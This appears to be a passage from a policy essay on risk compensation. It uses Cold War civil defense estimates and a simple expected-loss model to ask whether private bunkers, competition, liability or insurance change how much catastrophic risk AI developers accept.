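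Others thought the planners were overestimating how many people civil defense could save. Scientific American's *Limited Nuclear War* reported calculations that any nuclear strike large enough to matter militarily would cause devastating casualties. In the model's terms, leaders might go to war because they greatly overestimated s.

### American alarm about Soviet shelters

By the 1970s the Soviet Union had far more civil defense than the United States, and some Americans feared that it was preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. In October 1977 Samuel Huntington, a political scientist on the National Security Council staff, summarized a 350-page intelligence study of the Soviet program. *Principal Findings and Political Implications of Interagency Study of Soviet Civil Defense* (Huntington, 1977) reported that the program had 117,000 full-time workers and blast shelters for about 110,000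 leaders and 10 to 20% of the urban population. Copying it would have cost the United States about $2 billion a year, more than 20 times what it was spending on its own program.

The most alarming figures were estimates of how many Soviet citizens would die if the United States fired 2,200 weapons at economic targets.

| Soviet time to prepare | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|
| Less than 2 hours | 50–70 million |
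| Less than 24 hours | More than 50 million |
| 2–3 days | 15–20 million |
| More than 7 days | 5–10 million |

With a week to prepare, deaths fall by seven-eighths, from about 60 million to about 7.5 million. If Soviet leaders had cared only about the number of deaths and had trusted estimates like these, s would have been 0.875 and they would have accepted eight times as much risk of war.

The intelligence agencies did not think Soviet leaders reasoned this way. In their study, the agencies expected a nuclear war to wreck Soviet industry and break down the economy whatever happened to the population. They also judged that Soviet leaders could not be confident that their shelters and evacuation plans would work, and concluded that civil defense would "not embolden them deliberately" to accept a higher risk of nuclear attack. Evacuation time was another restraint, since a week spent emptying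 cities would have warned the United States that something was wrong.

Huntington still expected the study to leak, produce demands that the United States "do something," and affect the debate over limiting nuclear weapons. So one country's shelters can worsen an arms race even if they don't make its leaders bolder.

Later intelligence was slightly less reassuring. The CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense* (1986) judged that Soviet leaders saw their program as an advantage over the United States, though their choices in a crisis would depend on many other military and political factors. The State Department disagreed and saw no sign that the leaders thought the program added more than marginally to Soviet strength. The agencies expected at least 30 million immediate Soviet casualties if the country had time to carry out all its shelter and evacuation plans, and at least 162 million if it did almost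 nothing. But many citizens treated civil defense exercises as a chance to socialize, and shelters held only about 11% of the urban population.

All of these are American judgments about what Soviet leaders believed. Soviet records of decisions in a crisis would be better evidence. Kennedy's question about evacuating Miami during the Cuban missile crisis shows that a president considering military action may think about civil defense, but not that a better answer would have led him to attack. At most, the Cold War evidence suggests that protection was one influence among many, and probably a weak one when leaders doubted that it would work.

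Switzerland and Finland have had some of the world's best shelters for decades without becoming more aggressive. But they have no nuclear weapons and never planned to start a war, so they are a poor test of what a more ambitious government would do.

### AI developers with somewhere to go

Critics worry that private refuges give powerful people less stake in everyone else's survival. If the people who decide when to release an AI system expect their families to survive a disaster, they may press less hard for safety tests and regulation.

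Hetzner and Ivanova reported that Sutskever wanted to build a bunker before releasing AGI. Of the cases on record, this plan best fits the worry that refuges make people take greater risks, because of that timing. The bunker would have reduced the danger of the release only for the people releasing AGI. But nothing suggests that OpenAI would have released AGI sooner if it had a bunker.

A refuge would also remove much less of an AI executive's loss than the 50% in the example. The executive would still lose friends, relatives, the world they know and most of their wealth, which is largely in shares that would become worthless. Suppose the executive's immediate family accounts for half of what is at stake, and a refuge raises the family's chance of survival from 30% to 50%. The expected loss then falls from 85% of the total to 75%, so s is about 0.12 and the limit on acceptable risk rises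 from 5% to about 5.7%. In a takeover by a hostile AI, s would be smaller still. An executive who believes Altman's statement that none of his preparations would help if AGI went wrong should behave as though they had no refuge.

Competition may influence developers' risk-taking more than refuges do. A developer that expects a rival to release a similar system anyway may count only the risk that its own release adds. If the risk is 20% without its system and 21% with it, the developer counts one percentage point and goes ahead with or without a bunker. Some executives who put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more may use this reasoning to justify continuing.

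Shulman and Thornley describe a further problem, the winner's curse. When several developers judge the same danger separately, the one that most underestimates it is the most likely to deploy. Suppose the true risk is 10%, and each developer independently has a 15% chance of estimating it below 5% and a 50% chance of estimating it below 10%. The table shows the chance that at least one developer deploys if a refuge raises the highest risk each will accept from 5% to 10%.

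| Developers | Chance that at least one deploys |
|---|---|
| One, without a refuge | 15% |
| One, with a refuge | 50% |
| Five, none with a refuge | 56% |
| Five, one with a refuge | 74% |

In this example, competition alone does slightly more harm than a refuge alone, even though the refuge is very good. With the more realistic s of 0.12, competition would matter far more. But having several competitors doesn't make a refuge harmless, because only one of them has to become bolder.

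Nobody seems to have published a study that tests whether refuges make AI developers take greater risks. Such a study would be hard to do well because few owners disclose their refuges, and people who buy them may differ from those who don't. An executive who pays for a bunker probably takes catastrophe more seriously than one who dismisses the idea, and might be more careful for that reason. Maheshri and Winston raise a similar problem with seat belts, since cautious drivers are more likely to wear them.

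Refuges could plausibly make their owners take greater risks, but this is unproven, and the effect is probably small for most owners. It deserves the most attention when an owner is very confident in their refuge and few people can overrule them.

### Protecting everyone

Protection that covers the whole population creates much less of this problem than a private refuge. In the earlier example, people other than the developer would lose 980 in a catastrophe. Without any refuges, the developer accepts a risk of up to 5%, and at that limit everyone else's expected loss is 49. If only the developer gets a refuge, and it halves the developer's own loss, the limit rises to 10% and everyone else's expected loss doubles to 98. If everyone gets equally good protection, the limit still rises to 10%, but everyone else would lose only 490 in a catastrophe, so their expected loss stays at 49.

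So the public is no worse off even if the developer takes as much extra risk as the model allows, and it gains if the developer takes less, as most drivers seem to. Protection for everyone also helps in wars and epidemics that no AI developer caused.

The protected public might become careless too, but the evidence from COVID-19 doesn't show that it would. Millest, Saeed and colleagues (2024) reviewed 47 papers in *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours* and found no consistent evidence for or against risk compensation. In most of the laboratory experiments, people kept less distance from someone in a mask, but in five of six field experiments, they kept at least as much distance when masks were in use. The field experiments are probably the better guide because they observed people in real shops and streets, though the reviewers rated only nine of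 the 47 papers as high quality.

A government with a large stockpile of respirators might allow AI research that it would otherwise have stopped, much as Kahn hoped that civil defense would let a president take a firmer line. This would be a serious mistake if the research could lead to an AI takeover, because respirators don't protect against most of that danger.

### Making developers bear the loss

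Liability has the opposite effect to a refuge, because it adds to what a developer loses in a catastrophe. If the developer must also pay damages F, deployment is worthwhile for it only when p is below G / ((1 − s) × L + F). With a refuge that halves the loss, damages of 10 bring this limit back from 10% to 5%. Damages of 90 bring it down to 1%, which is the limit for deployment to be worthwhile for society as a whole.

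The money would be hard to collect. A developer can't pay more than it owns, and after a global catastrophe there may be no court to order it to pay. The developer would know this in advance and might ignore the threat. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a partial solution in 2024. Courts would award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, and developers would have to carry insurance. Developers would then pay for dangerous behavior while courts and insurers still existed.

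Unlike a bunker, insurance would also reward developers for caution, provided the insurer could see how careful they were and estimate the risk. If the risk is 5% and the damages are 10, the fair premium is 0.5, or half of what the developer gains by deploying. But prominent estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe range from well below 10% to 99.99%, so no insurer could be confident of the fair premium.

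Paying executives only after several years without an accident would barely lower the highest risk they would accept, from 5% to 4.8% without the refuge and from 10% to 9.1% with it. They would lose the gain if a catastrophe happened, but that is too unlikely to deter them much.

Banning private refuges would not achieve much either. In the example, a ban would lower the developer's limit from 10% to 5%, which is still five times what is acceptable for everyone together, and it would leave some families less safe in a nuclear war. Requiring outside approval before release is more promising, because the decision would no longer depend on how much the developer expected to lose. The approving officials would need to have no bunkers of their own, or at least not count on them.
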